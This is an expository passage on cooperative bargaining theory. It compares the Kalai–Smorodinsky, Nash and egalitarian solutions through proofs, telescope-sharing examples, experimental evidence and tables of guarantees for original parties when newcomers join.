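Thomson proved in 1983 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity. The abstract of *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* lists only "Pareto-optimality", but this has to mean the weak form, because the solution can violate the strong form. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes a three-party problem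 in which the solution gives everyone 1/2 although another feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Like the proof of the egalitarian theorem, this proof adds imaginary parties. The full telescope triangle is too easy an example, because A and B are in identical positions once we measure each group's utility as a fraction of its ideal. Suppose instead that B's instrument can use only 80 nights, so that x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1 and y ≤ 40. Let F be any rule that satisfies the five axioms.

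1. Measure each group's utility as a fraction of its ideal, u = x/100 for A and v = y/40 for B. The feasible set becomes u + 0.8v ≤ 1 with v ≤ 1, and both ideal utilities are 1. By scale invariance, if we know what F selects here, we know what it selects in the original units.
2. Imagine a third party C, with utility w, and let the three face the constraints u + 0.8v ≤ 1, v + 0.8w ≤ 1 and w + 0.8u ≤ 1. A now stands to B as B stands to C and as C stands to A.
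3. Rename A as B, B as C and C as A. The three constraints change places and the feasible set stays the same, so by anonymity all three parties get the same utility. By weak Pareto optimality, it is the highest equal utility that the constraints allow. This is 1/1.8, or five ninths.
4. Let C withdraw with nothing. Setting w = 0 leaves u + 0.8v ≤ 1, v ≤ 1 and 0.8u ≤ 1. The last constraint follows from the first, so A and B face exactly the set in step 1. By population monotonicity, each gets at least five ninths.
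5. Neither group can get more than five ninths in that set unless the other gets less. F therefore gives each group five ninths of its ideal, or (55.6, 22.2) in the original units, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

The same proof works for any two-party set S. After rescaling, let T contain every (x₁, x₂, x₃) for which the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₃) and (x₃, x₁) all lie in S. Each party comes first in one pair and second in another. If k is the largest equal payoff in S, it is also the largest equal payoff in T, and F gives it to all three parties. When the third party gets zero, the second and third pairs require only that x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ 1, which is true at every point of S.

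Step 3 needs anonymity, whereas symmetry was enough for the egalitarian theorem. Symmetry applies only if the set T stays the same however the parties exchange names, and T changes if A and B alone swap. T stays the same only when all three parties shift together, each taking the next one's name.

The construction also fails if the ideal utilities differ. Suppose we make the three copies in the original units. In the copy that pairs C with A, A occupies B's position, which allows at most 40. When C withdraws, A can still get no more than 40, although it could get 100 in the original set. Anything we concluded from population monotonicity would then be about a smaller problem than the one we want to solve. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, and scale invariance lets us rescale without claiming that A's best outcome is as valuable as B's.

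### Three or more original parties

With three original parties, A, B and C, the proof needs four more. It labels the original parties 1, 2 and 4 and the new ones 3, 5, 6 and 7, and it requires the payoffs of each of the following seven groups to lie in a copy of S.

| Group | In A's position | In B's position | In C's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 6 |
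| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Fifth | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Sixth | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Seventh | 7 | 1 | 3 |

This arrangement is called the Fano plane. It has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Here the points are parties and the lines are groups.

If every party takes the next number, and 7 becomes 1, each group becomes the one below it and the last becomes the first, so the feasible set doesn't change. By anonymity, all seven parties therefore get the same payoff, and by weak Pareto optimality this is k, the largest equal payoff in S. Now suppose parties 3, 5, 6 and 7 leave with nothing. The payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 must still lie in S, because those parties form the first group. Every other group contains just one of them, so it only limits that party to its ideal utility of 1. This leaves the original problem, and by population monotonicity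 each original party gets at least k.

No two groups can share two members. With only four parties in a circle, one group would be 1, 2, 3 and the next 2, 3, 4. If the original parties were 1, 2 and 3, after party 4 withdrew, 2 and 3 would have to satisfy both the limits that S places on B and C and those on A and B, which could rule out outcomes that S allows.

For any number n of original parties, a similar arrangement has 2ⁿ − 1 parties at a round table, with the original ones in seats 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The clockwise distance from one original party to another is different for every ordered pair, so if the pattern is rotated to a new position, it shares at most one seat with the old one. The table has three seats for two original parties, seven for three and fifteen for four. Unlike in the egalitarian theorem, the number of imagined parties doesn't depend on how unequal the original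 parties' opportunities are.

The last step of the proof uses continuity only when there are three or more original parties. With two, the point (k, k) is always Pareto optimal, so F must choose it if each party gets at least k. With three, (k, k, k) may be only weakly Pareto optimal, so F might give one party more than k. Continuity rules this out as in the egalitarian proof, because adding a slightly higher equal point to S leaves the ideal utilities at 1.

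### What the theorem asks a critic to give up

Of the axioms in this theorem, the egalitarian solution violates only scale invariance, and the Nash solution violates only population monotonicity. The set we used in the proof is an example of the Nash solution's violation. With C present, each of the three parties gets five ninths of its ideal utility. Without C, the Nash solution gives A 50 and B 25 in the original units. A had 55.6 with C present, so A gains from C's presence and B loses.

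Together, Thomson's two theorems imply that no weakly Pareto optimal, anonymous and continuous rule can satisfy population monotonicity, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives all at once. Someone who wants solidarity with newcomers must therefore choose between scale invariance and independence. Keeping independence leads to equal gains, which require comparing utility between people, while keeping scale invariance leads to equal fractions, which require a view about what each party could have had.

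The second choice seems better where no common measure of gain exists. But Chen and Hooker object that an axiom that makes utilities incomparable arguably excludes the comparisons we need to judge fairness. Suppose two patients share a drug, and the full supply would give one ten more years of life and the other ten more days. If the benefit is proportional to the dose and each patient's utility is the time gained, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each half the drug, for gains of five years and five days. One might favour the first patient because more is at stake, or the second because that patient gains so little, but neither reason can affect the division. Anyone who defends the rule has to hold that equal relative concessions are fair whatever the absolute amounts.

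Even with scale invariance, the outcome depends on how people value things. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, a candidate country whose utility is proportional to the tariff gets a tariff of 0.5, while one whose utility is the square root of the tariff gets only 0.38. The second candidate is more risk-averse. It values a moderate tariff almost as much as a high one, so it needs a lower tariff to reach a given fraction of its ideal. Kıbrıs cites a general result from 1981 that a party in a two-party negotiation does better under both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions when its opponent is more risk-averse. A party could therefore gain by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is, though not by multiplying all its utilities by the same number.

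### Options that nobody expects to use

The rule's reliance on ideal utilities is its most distinctive feature and the easiest to attack. A party's ideal utility is the most it could get if the others got only what they would have without an agreement. The others have no reason to accept such an outcome, yet a change in one party's ideal utility changes what everyone gets.

Suppose that B's instrument can use only 50 nights. The ideal point is then (100, 25), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group two thirds of its ideal, or 66.7 nights for A and 33.3 for B. If B pays for an upgrade that lets it use all 100 nights, each group gets 50. B gains 16.7 nights from being able to use more than 50, although it will never do so under this rule. The upgrade only transfers nights from A to B, but B would be willing to pay for it. Under the Nash solution, B gets 50 nights with or without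 the upgrade, so it has no incentive to buy it.

This is also the two-party problem on which the two rules disagree most, if we measure utilities as fractions of the ideal. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, proved that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are never more than √5/6, or about 0.37, apart on this scale. They are that far apart here, where the Nash solution selects (1/2, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (2/3, 2/3). With the 50-night limit, (1/2, 1) gives A half of what it could use and B everything it could use. Steinerberger comments that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores a large advantage held by one party in this case, while the Nash solution perhaps overemphasizes it.

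Whether B deserves 33 nights or 50 depends on what its limit means. If the groups are like creditors of a bankrupt firm, with valid claims to 100 and 50 nights, it seems natural to give each the same percentage of its claim, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. But B's limit reflects its instrument's capacity, not a documented debt. If both groups have an equal right to the telescope, it is hard to see why A should get more nights because B could not have used all of them.

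An arbitrator could refuse to count some extreme options, but would then need a principle for deciding which ones. The standard definition already makes such a choice by ignoring outcomes that leave some other party worse off than no agreement. A variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, which *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* describes, counts these as well. The two rules can differ when a party's best outcome is one that another party would reject. Scale invariance and population monotonicity do not determine which possibilities give a party a legitimate claim, so the argument for the rule needs a separate account of this.

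### Parties who can go to court

A different argument for the rule comes from bargains in which the parties can send small disputes to a third party. Kapeller and Steinerberger imagine a divorcing couple who use a bargaining rule to divide all their property except one vase, which a court awards at random. The ruling shifts the disagreement point slightly, in a direction neither spouse can predict. A spouse who gains from this on average has a reason to keep taking small disputes to court.

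In their example, the first party's payoff x is at most 1, the second's is at most 1 − x/2, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.73, 0.63). If each ruling moves the disagreement point by a small distance ε, the second party gains about 0.17ε on average under the Nash solution and about 0.057ε² under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When ε = 0.01, these gains are about 0.0017 and 0.000006. The second party therefore has a reason to litigate under both rules, but a much weaker one under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

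Kapeller and Steinerberger also proved that exactly one scale-invariant rule removes this incentive altogether. Because that rule is sometimes inefficient, they treat it as a minimum that any reasonable solution should improve on for both parties. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always seems to do so, which they count in its favor. The argument covers only two parties and a court that decides at random, and real courts usually try to do better than chance.

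### Laboratory evidence

Experiments can test whether the rule describes how people bargain. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, most of them students. In each round, two anonymous participants had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, exchanging proposals and chatting freely. The experimenters paid one euro cent or one yen for every egg. The participants' farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily high production was taxed, and how many hens each participant would have if the talks failed. Both participants could see how much each would earn from any division. There were 12 such situations, and participants met a new partner in every round.

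The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly. The most common agreement was equal earnings. The "deal-me-out" rule's predictions were closest on average, followed by the egalitarian solution's. Deal-me-out divides earnings equally unless this would leave one player worse off than no agreement, in which case that player gets the disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. In five of the 12 situations, equal earnings would have left one player worse off than no agreement. A significant fraction of pairs chose equal earnings anyway, but rarely when that player would have had to give up 62 per cent or more of the disagreement payoff.

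The data supported monotonicity, the axiom on which Kalai and Smorodinsky had built their case against Nash, but also independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates. They contradicted scale invariance, which both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy. When a hen laid more eggs for one player, the pair adjusted the division to keep their earnings close. This is strong evidence against using either solution to predict how people divide money when they can see each other's earnings. It is weaker evidence against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as advice to an arbitrator, because money gave the participants a common measure of gain, and the solution is most attractive when no such measure exists.

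Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, had buyers and sellers negotiate how much the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay. When buyers had plenty of money, the Nash solution and Kalai's proportional solution predicted the same trade, and the results implied that the two sides had equal bargaining power, which makes the proportional solution the egalitarian one. In two further treatments, they limited the buyers' money so that the predictions differed, and the trades strongly supported equal gains over the Nash solution.

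Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Duffy and colleagues did not test that solution. They left it out partly because it responds to limits on the buyer's money much as the Nash solution does. If so, their results probably count against it too.

Other findings are mixed. According to Duffy and colleagues, Nydegger and Owen's participants in 1974 did not reliably reach the Nash outcome, and Douglas Heckathorn found in 1978 that people were more likely to reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Galeotti and colleagues (2018) let pairs choose among two or three fixed allocations by online chat. Duffy and colleagues report that the results fitted neither solution, and that many pairs preferred an unequal allocation with a larger total to an equal, efficient one.

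Navarro and Veszteg, Duffy and colleagues, Galeotti and colleagues, and Nydegger and Owen all studied bargaining between two people. None of them added or removed a person, so we cannot tell from their results whether people would object if one of the original parties gained from a newcomer's arrival.

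## The case for the Nash product, which breaks the newcomer condition

Suppose an observatory has two telescopes. Group A uses only the first, while Group B needs both on the same night to combine their light. Each group's utility is the fraction of the year's nights on which it observes, x for A and y for B. The groups cannot observe on the same night, so the feasible set is x + y ≤ 1, and all three rules select (1/2, 1/2). The second telescope is idle on A's nights.

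Then group C arrives, which uses only the second telescope. C's interests clash with B's but not with A's, so the three groups face x + y ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1, where z is C's utility. If C gets nothing, A and B face their original problem, so C has brought no new resources. The product is largest when A and C both observe whenever B does not. Then x and z both equal 1 − y, and the product is (1 − y)²y, which is largest at y = 1/3. The Nash outcome is therefore (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). C's arrival raises A's share of the nights from one half to two thirds, which violates population monotonicity.

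The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). C observes on the same nights as A, and neither A nor B gains or loses.

The Nash solution moves away from equal shares because a concession by B now helps two groups. If each side starts with half the nights and B gives up 1 per cent of its nights, A and C each gain 1 per cent, so the product rises by about 1 per cent. Before C arrived, A's gain and B's loss would have cancelled out. The product stops rising when B is down to a third of the nights, because a night is then twice as large a percentage of B's total as of A's or C's, and B's loss offsets both their gains. Further newcomers with C's interests would reduce B's share and increase A's.

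### Nash's theorem

Defenders of the Nash solution accept this result because no other rule satisfies all four of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proved this in 1950 for two parties. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, suggests that he kept to two because larger groups might form coalitions, which the model leaves out.

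Vartiainen gives a short proof for any number of parties, which the single telescope can again illustrate. Suppose B can use only 50 of the 100 nights, so x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1 and y ≤ 25. The Nash outcome is (50, 25). Let F be any rule that satisfies the four axioms.

1. Choose new units in which the Nash outcome is (1, 1), by setting u = x/50 and v = y/25. The constraints become u + v ≤ 2 and v ≤ 1.
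2. Ignore the limit on B for a moment. The set u + v ≤ 2 is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality F selects (1, 1).
3. Restore the limit v ≤ 1. The point (1, 1) is still feasible, so by independence F still selects it. By scale invariance, F selects (50, 25) in the original units.

In general, after rescaling so that the Nash outcome gives each of n parties 1, no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than n. If one did, the parties could agree to a lottery that gives it a small probability and otherwise selects the Nash outcome. Near (1, …, 1), the product changes by about as much as the sum, so this lottery would raise the product, which the Nash outcome already maximises. The feasible set therefore lies inside the symmetric set where utilities add up to at most n, and the three steps apply.

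### Ranking outcomes

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four axioms. If the options removed all favoured one party, Thomson asked in 1994, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" One answer is that an arbitrator should be able to rank the possible outcomes and choose the best available. Removing an outcome the arbitrator would not have chosen then makes no difference.

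Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, apply this idea to rules that can select several outcomes at once. An efficient and continuous rule of this kind satisfies their version of independence exactly when it selects the top outcomes in a single complete ranking. If the rule is also scale invariant, it must rank outcomes by a product of utilities, possibly with unequal weights for the parties.

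A change of units multiplies a party's utility by a constant, and so adds a constant to its logarithm. A ranking that ignores units can therefore depend only on differences in logarithms, which measure proportional changes. Nakada and Nakamura show that it must add up these differences with fixed weights, and equal weights give the Nash solution. So an arbitrator who wants to rank outcomes without comparing the parties' units of utility has little choice beyond the weights. The arbitrator also has to accept A's gain, because the sum counts the benefit to A as well as the benefit to C when B gives up a night.

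One can still deny that a single ranking exists. Nakada and Nakamura themselves argue that some outcomes may be incomparable when efficiency conflicts with equity. They weaken independence to allow for this and obtain "coarse Nash solutions", which select larger sets of outcomes. Each set still contains everything that some weighted Nash solution would select, so their objection makes the rule less decisive but doesn't replace it with a different compromise.

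### Leaving with a share or with nothing

The Nash solution also has its own property for groups that change in size, called consistency. It requires that if some parties leave and their agreed payoffs stay fixed, each remaining party gets the same payoff as before.

Population monotonicity concerns parties who leave with nothing. In the two-telescope example, C might leave the talks with its nights guaranteed by contract, or it might withdraw its application. If C keeps its two thirds of the nights, B can have at most one third, so A and B maximize their product at (2/3, 1/3), as they had already agreed. If C withdraws, A and B return to (1/2, 1/2), and A loses a sixth of the year's nights.

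| Rule | A, B and C together | A and B after C leaves with its share | A and B after C leaves with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Nash | (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the first test and passes the second. Once C's half of the nights is fixed, the most that B could get falls from all the nights to half of them, while A could still get all of them. The rule then moves nights from B to A, although the old agreement is still feasible and neither group's needs have changed. If C's contract has weakened B's position, as a defender could reply, then A has a reason to reopen the agreement as soon as C signs.

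John Harsanyi introduced a two-party form of consistency in 1959. As Lensberg explains it, a party will reject a proposed agreement if it sees that it would do better by renegotiating with one other party while everyone else's payoff stays the same. Harsanyi showed that if a continuous rule is consistent in this sense and selects the Nash solution in every two-party problem, it must also select it for larger groups. Lensberg extended consistency to subgroups of any size and dropped the assumption about two-party problems.

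The resulting theorem, which Lensberg published as an article in 1988, is that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency. The theorem does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Lensberg concludes that the Nash solution depends on that axiom less than people often think. Someone who doubts the axiom because of Thomson's question about lost options can therefore still have a reason to accept the Nash solution.

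Lensberg also reads consistency as a principle of fairness, by which a division is not a fair compromise for a whole group if it is unfair to some of its members considered by themselves. This matters when public bodies each serve part of the population. A municipal electricity company and a public university, for example, might each be told to divide costs and benefits fairly among their own users. Unless the idea of fairness satisfies consistency, these separate decisions may not produce a division that is fair for society as a whole.

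Lensberg shows that the theorem still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the weaker requirement that a party on its own gets the most it can. To see why, suppose one party could gain without anyone else losing. If the others left with their payoffs, the remaining party, now alone, would take the extra gain, so the original outcome would not have been consistent.

Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, find that dropping efficiency from Lensberg's theorem allows only one other rule, which always leaves everyone at the disagreement point. Dropping efficiency from Thomson's egalitarian theorem, by contrast, allows the whole family of truncated rules. This gives a descriptive theorist some reason to prefer Lensberg's foundation, where the assumption that every party gains something can replace efficiency.

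Lensberg's theorem also holds with as few as three potential parties, rather than an unlimited pool, if continuity is assumed. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, shows that a weaker form of continuity is enough.

Since the Nash solution violates population monotonicity, the theorem implies that no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, consistency and population monotonicity together. Giving up scale invariance eases the conflict. The egalitarian solution passes both tests in the table, although it violates consistency in cases like the rectangle, where one party can gain without the other losing. The derivation of the Nash product from consistency also depends on scale invariance. Driesen reports that replacing scale invariance with individual monotonicity leaves only the leximin solution, which raises the worst-off party as far as possible,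 then the next worst-off, and so on.

When C leaves with its share, A and B have the same options as they had with C's payoff held fixed, so they seem to have little reason to reopen their agreement. If C instead leaves with nothing, A and B have more to share, and we should expect some change. Consistency is therefore easier to justify than population monotonicity as a test of whether an agreement will last. But it does not settle the moral question behind population monotonicity, which is who should give something up to provide a newcomer's share.

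### Offers and counter-offers

Some models of negotiation also support the Nash solution. In one that Vartiainen describes, a party proposes an agreement, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. The first party to refuse makes the next proposal after a short delay, which slightly reduces the value of any agreement. If the parties are dividing a fixed amount, are equally patient and ignore earlier rounds when deciding what to do, the agreement approaches the Nash solution as the delay shrinks. If some parties are more patient, it approaches a weighted Nash solution that favours them.

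With three or more parties, however, strategies that punish past behaviour can support any division. Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano solved this in 1996 by letting a party that accepts an offer leave at once with its share. The others continue bargaining, and when only two remain there is a single equilibrium. The procedure works because its outcome is consistent.

These results do not apply to the two telescopes, so they are not a strong reason to expect A to gain from C's arrival. Vartiainen notes that the first model leads to the Nash solution only if the boundary of the feasible set is smooth. The two-telescope boundary has a sharp edge where A and C get the same amount, and Vartiainen gives a set of exactly this form as an example of what can go wrong.

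Suppose a delay reduces the value of an agreement to a fraction δ of what it was. Let b be what B gets when it proposes, and let a be what A or C gets when it proposes. B must offer A and C δa each, and they can observe on the same nights, so b = 1 − δa. When A or C proposes, it must offer B δb, so a = 1 − δb. Both a and b are therefore 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1/2 as the delay shrinks. The groups get half the nights each, as under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and A gains nothing.

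If the edge were even slightly rounded, rapid enough offers would again lead to an outcome close to (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The model's prediction for this case depends on a detail that no one could measure in practice, so it gives little support to either side.

### Is A's gain unfair?

The case against the Nash outcome is that C could have had half the nights without taking any from A or B, by using the second telescope while A used the first. Instead, B loses a third of its nights and A gets a third more than it had, though A has no stronger claim to the telescopes than before. A also has a reason to encourage groups like C to apply, while B has a reason to keep them out. Under the other two rules, neither A nor B would care whether C applied.

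Defenders of the Nash solution can reply that A's gain takes nothing from anyone. Once B has only a third of the nights, the first telescope is free for the other two thirds, and leaving it idle would not help B or C. The dispute is then about whether B should have lost nights.

It should, because each night that B observes now takes a night from each of two other groups, whereas before C arrived it took a night from only one. The Nash outcome divides the use of the telescopes equally. If each telescope runs for 100 nights, there are 200 telescope-nights, and each group uses 66.7. B observes on 33.3 nights because it needs both telescopes each time. Under equal gains, B uses 100 telescope-nights, as many as A and C together. It also used 100 before C arrived, but half of those were on a telescope that nobody else wanted.

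This reply works best if B is responsible for needing two telescopes. If B could use one but prefers a method that needs two, it seems reasonable for B to get fewer nights when the second telescope is in demand. The reply is weaker if B has no alternative. If A, B and C were patients, and B's illness required two machines at once while A and C needed one each, many people would think B should get as much treatment time as the others. The feasible set may be the same in both cases, and if so, none of the three rules can treat them differently.

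A's gain is therefore best seen as a side effect of now having to give up more for each of B's nights. This answers the complaint that A is profiting from C's arrival, but not B's complaint that it alone bears the resulting loss.

### What people choose as a compromise

The Nash outcome lies between equal shares and the outcome with the largest total. Maximizing the sum of utilities in the two-telescope example would give A and C all the nights and B none. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the Nash product to the utilitarian sum when the two select different outcomes.

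Participants imagined that a local health department was choosing among three proposals that would each affect three equal-sized groups. The benefits were shorter waits, less travel, cheaper visits or more years of life. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by 51 dollars for one group and 1 dollar for each of the others. The second cut it by 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third by 51 dollars for everyone. The second had the largest sum and the third had the largest product. Participants had to pick the best compromise.

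In the main study, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The two rules gave different results in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, and Moore and colleagues used 18 of those 162. Participants saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, both charts, or neither. Each version produced 216 responses.

| Visual aid | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
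|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would have given 33 per cent for each. The preference for the product was strongest with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, so the charts do not seem to have caused this preference. They helped people understand the task. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, 42 per cent of responses without a chart selected it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with one. The participants were online workers in the United States who had passed a chart-reading test that four out of five people failed.

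This is good evidence that people asked to judge a compromise from outside do not simply add up the benefits, but much weaker evidence for the Nash product in particular. Moore and colleagues also considered a sum with a penalty for inequality, and moderate penalties led to the same choices as the product in every scenario they reanalysed. The penalised sum requires comparing benefits across groups, which the Nash solution avoids. The experiment could not show whether people care about avoiding such comparisons, because all the groups' benefits in a scenario were in the same units.

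The main scenarios also don't separate the Nash product from the leximin solution. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, any proposal that gives fewer groups the minimum of 1 also has a larger product, and the two rules rank all proposals in the same order. The rules can disagree for other benefit values, and Moore and colleagues ran further scenarios with values drawn from the whole range from 1 to 101. Using both sets of scenarios, they found a strong preference for the Nash product over a rule that maximizes the smallest benefit, a close relative of the egalitarian solution. They did not test the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Every scenario also had the same three groups from the start, so participants never had to judge a gain like A's.

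## How much a newcomer can help or hurt an existing party

Population monotonicity concerns only whether an original party can gain when a newcomer arrives. A group that already has telescope time may care more about how much it could lose. When C joined A and B on the single telescope, A and B each kept two thirds of their nights under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions. On other feasible sets, an original party can keep much less.

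Thomson and Lensberg (1983), in *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division*, compared rules by their worst cases. Suppose n newcomers who bring no resources join m original parties, and let S and T again be the feasible sets before and after they arrive. The ratio Fᵢ(T)/Fᵢ(S) is original party i's new utility divided by its old one. A rule's *guarantee* is the smallest value this ratio can take on any feasible set, and its *opportunity* is the largest. If the ratio only approaches a limit, the limit counts. Both depend on m and n. A rule is population monotonic exactly when its opportunity is never above 1.

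### Losses under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

When n newcomers join, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees each original party at least 1/(n + 1) of its earlier utility, so a party can lose at most half of its utility when one newcomer joins and at most two thirds when two do. Let each party's utility be measured as a fraction of its ideal, and let μ be the fraction that the original parties get before anyone joins. The enlarged group could draw lots, with equal chances, between the old agreement and each newcomer's best outcome. Each original party would then expect at least μ/(n + 1), and each newcomer at least 1/(n + 1), which is no smaller because μ is at most 1. The solution selects the highest feasible common fraction, so everyone gets at least μ/(n + 1).

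A loss this large occurs in the two-telescope example if A and C, which need one telescope each, are the original groups. They can both observe every night. When B arrives, needing both telescopes at once, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group half the nights, so A and C keep exactly half of what they had.

The loss is this severe only because A and C did not compete with each other before, which made μ equal to 1. When μ is smaller, a different lottery gives a better bound. It gives the old agreement a probability of 1/(1 + nμ) and each newcomer's best outcome a probability of μ/(1 + nμ). Everyone then expects at least μ/(1 + nμ) of its ideal, so the original parties keep at least 1/(1 + nμ) of what they had. For parties who already compete closely, this is much better than the general guarantee of one half. If ten groups share one telescope equally, for example, μ is 0.1, and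 an eleventh group can take at most one eleventh of each group's nights.

The egalitarian solution has a guarantee of zero. Suppose A and B split 100 nights equally, and each night is worth one unit of utility to either of them. C then joins with an instrument so slow that a night is worth only 0.01 units to C. The largest equal gain falls from 50 to 0.98, and C observes on 98 of the 100 nights. If C's instrument were slower still, A and B would keep less, although the solution satisfies the newcomer condition.

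### The range under the Nash solution

Suppose groups A and B share 100 nights on a telescope and 150 hours on the computer that processes their data. A night of A's data takes 2.37 hours to process and a night of B's takes 0.63. Each group's utility is the number of nights it observes, and all the data must be processed. The Nash solution gives each group 50 nights, which uses up both the nights and the hours.

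C then joins, needing only computer time. The product is now largest when each group has 50 hours on the computer, which lets A process 21 nights and B 79. A therefore keeps 42 per cent of its nights, while B's rise by 58 per cent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A would fall from 39 nights to 26 and B from 61 to 41.

No feasible set with two original parties and one newcomer can produce a larger loss or gain under the Nash solution. The proof uses the same choice of units as the proof of Nash's theorem.

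1. Choose units in which the Nash outcome after C arrives is (1, 1, 1). No feasible outcome then has utilities that add up to more than 3.
2. Let (p, q) be the Nash outcome for A and B before C arrives. It is still feasible afterwards if C gets zero, so p + q ≤ 3.
3. By free disposal, A and B could also have had (1, 1) before C arrived. If we choose units in which (p, q) becomes (1, 1), this outcome becomes (1/p, 1/q). By the same reasoning as in step 1, 1/p + 1/q ≤ 2.
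4. Let r = 1/p, the ratio of A's new utility to its old one. Step 3 implies that q is at least 1/(2 − r), and step 2 then gives 1/r + 1/(2 − r) ≤ 3. This simplifies to 3r² − 6r + 2 ≤ 0, so r lies between 1 − 1/√3 and 1 + 1/√3, or 0.423 and 1.577.

With m original parties and n newcomers, the old utilities add up to at most m + n in these units, and their reciprocals add up to at most m. For any given r, these two limits are easiest to meet if all the original parties other than A had the same old utility. Substituting this gives

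(m + n)r² − m(n + 2)r + m ≤ 0,

so the guarantee and the opportunity are the two values of

[m(n + 2) ± √(mn(mn + 4m − 4))] / (2(m + n)).

Both values are attainable. To attain one of them, choose old utilities p₁, …, pₘ that meet both limits exactly. Then let T be the set of all outcomes in which the utilities of all parties add up to at most m + n and the original parties' utilities satisfy x₁/p₁ + … + xₘ/pₘ ≤ m. The computer example has this form after a change of units.

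| Original parties | Newcomers | Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee | Nash guarantee | Nash opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.407 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 2.34 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.500 | 0.382 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.293 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.272 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 5.92 |

An original party's worst possible loss is only a little larger under the Nash solution than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two rules differ much more in how much an original party can gain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an original party never gains when newcomers arrive, so its opportunity is always 1. Under the Nash solution, one of ten original parties could end up with almost six times its original utility when ten newcomers arrive.

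These extremes require fairly special circumstances. In the computer example, A's data takes almost four times as long to process as B's, and the telescope and the computer are both fully used before and after C arrives. If a night of A's data took two hours and a night of B's took one, C's arrival would halve A's nights from 50 to 25 and leave B's at 50. If both took an hour and a half, A and B would each lose a third of their nights. The bounds are useful to someone who must choose a rule without knowing which disputes it will be used to settle. Someone with a record of similar disputes would do better to calculate the outcomes each rule would have produced in them.

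### Which rule protects the original parties best?

No weakly Pareto optimal and anonymous rule has a guarantee above 1/(n + 1). Suppose m groups, including A, each observe every night with their own telescope, and n newcomers arrive who all want to use A's. The newcomers are in the same position as A, so an anonymous rule gives A and each of them the same number of nights, and A keeps at most 1/(n + 1) of what it had. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore has the highest guarantee possible for such a rule. *Wary of the worst* (Harless 2017) credits this result to Thomson and Lensberg's 1983 article.

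The ranking changes if we look at the original parties as a group. Thomson's *Collective guarantee structures*, also from 1983, studies how low the average of their ratios can fall. Harless calls this limit the *group guarantee* and reports Thomson's finding that the Nash solution has the highest one among the same class of rules.

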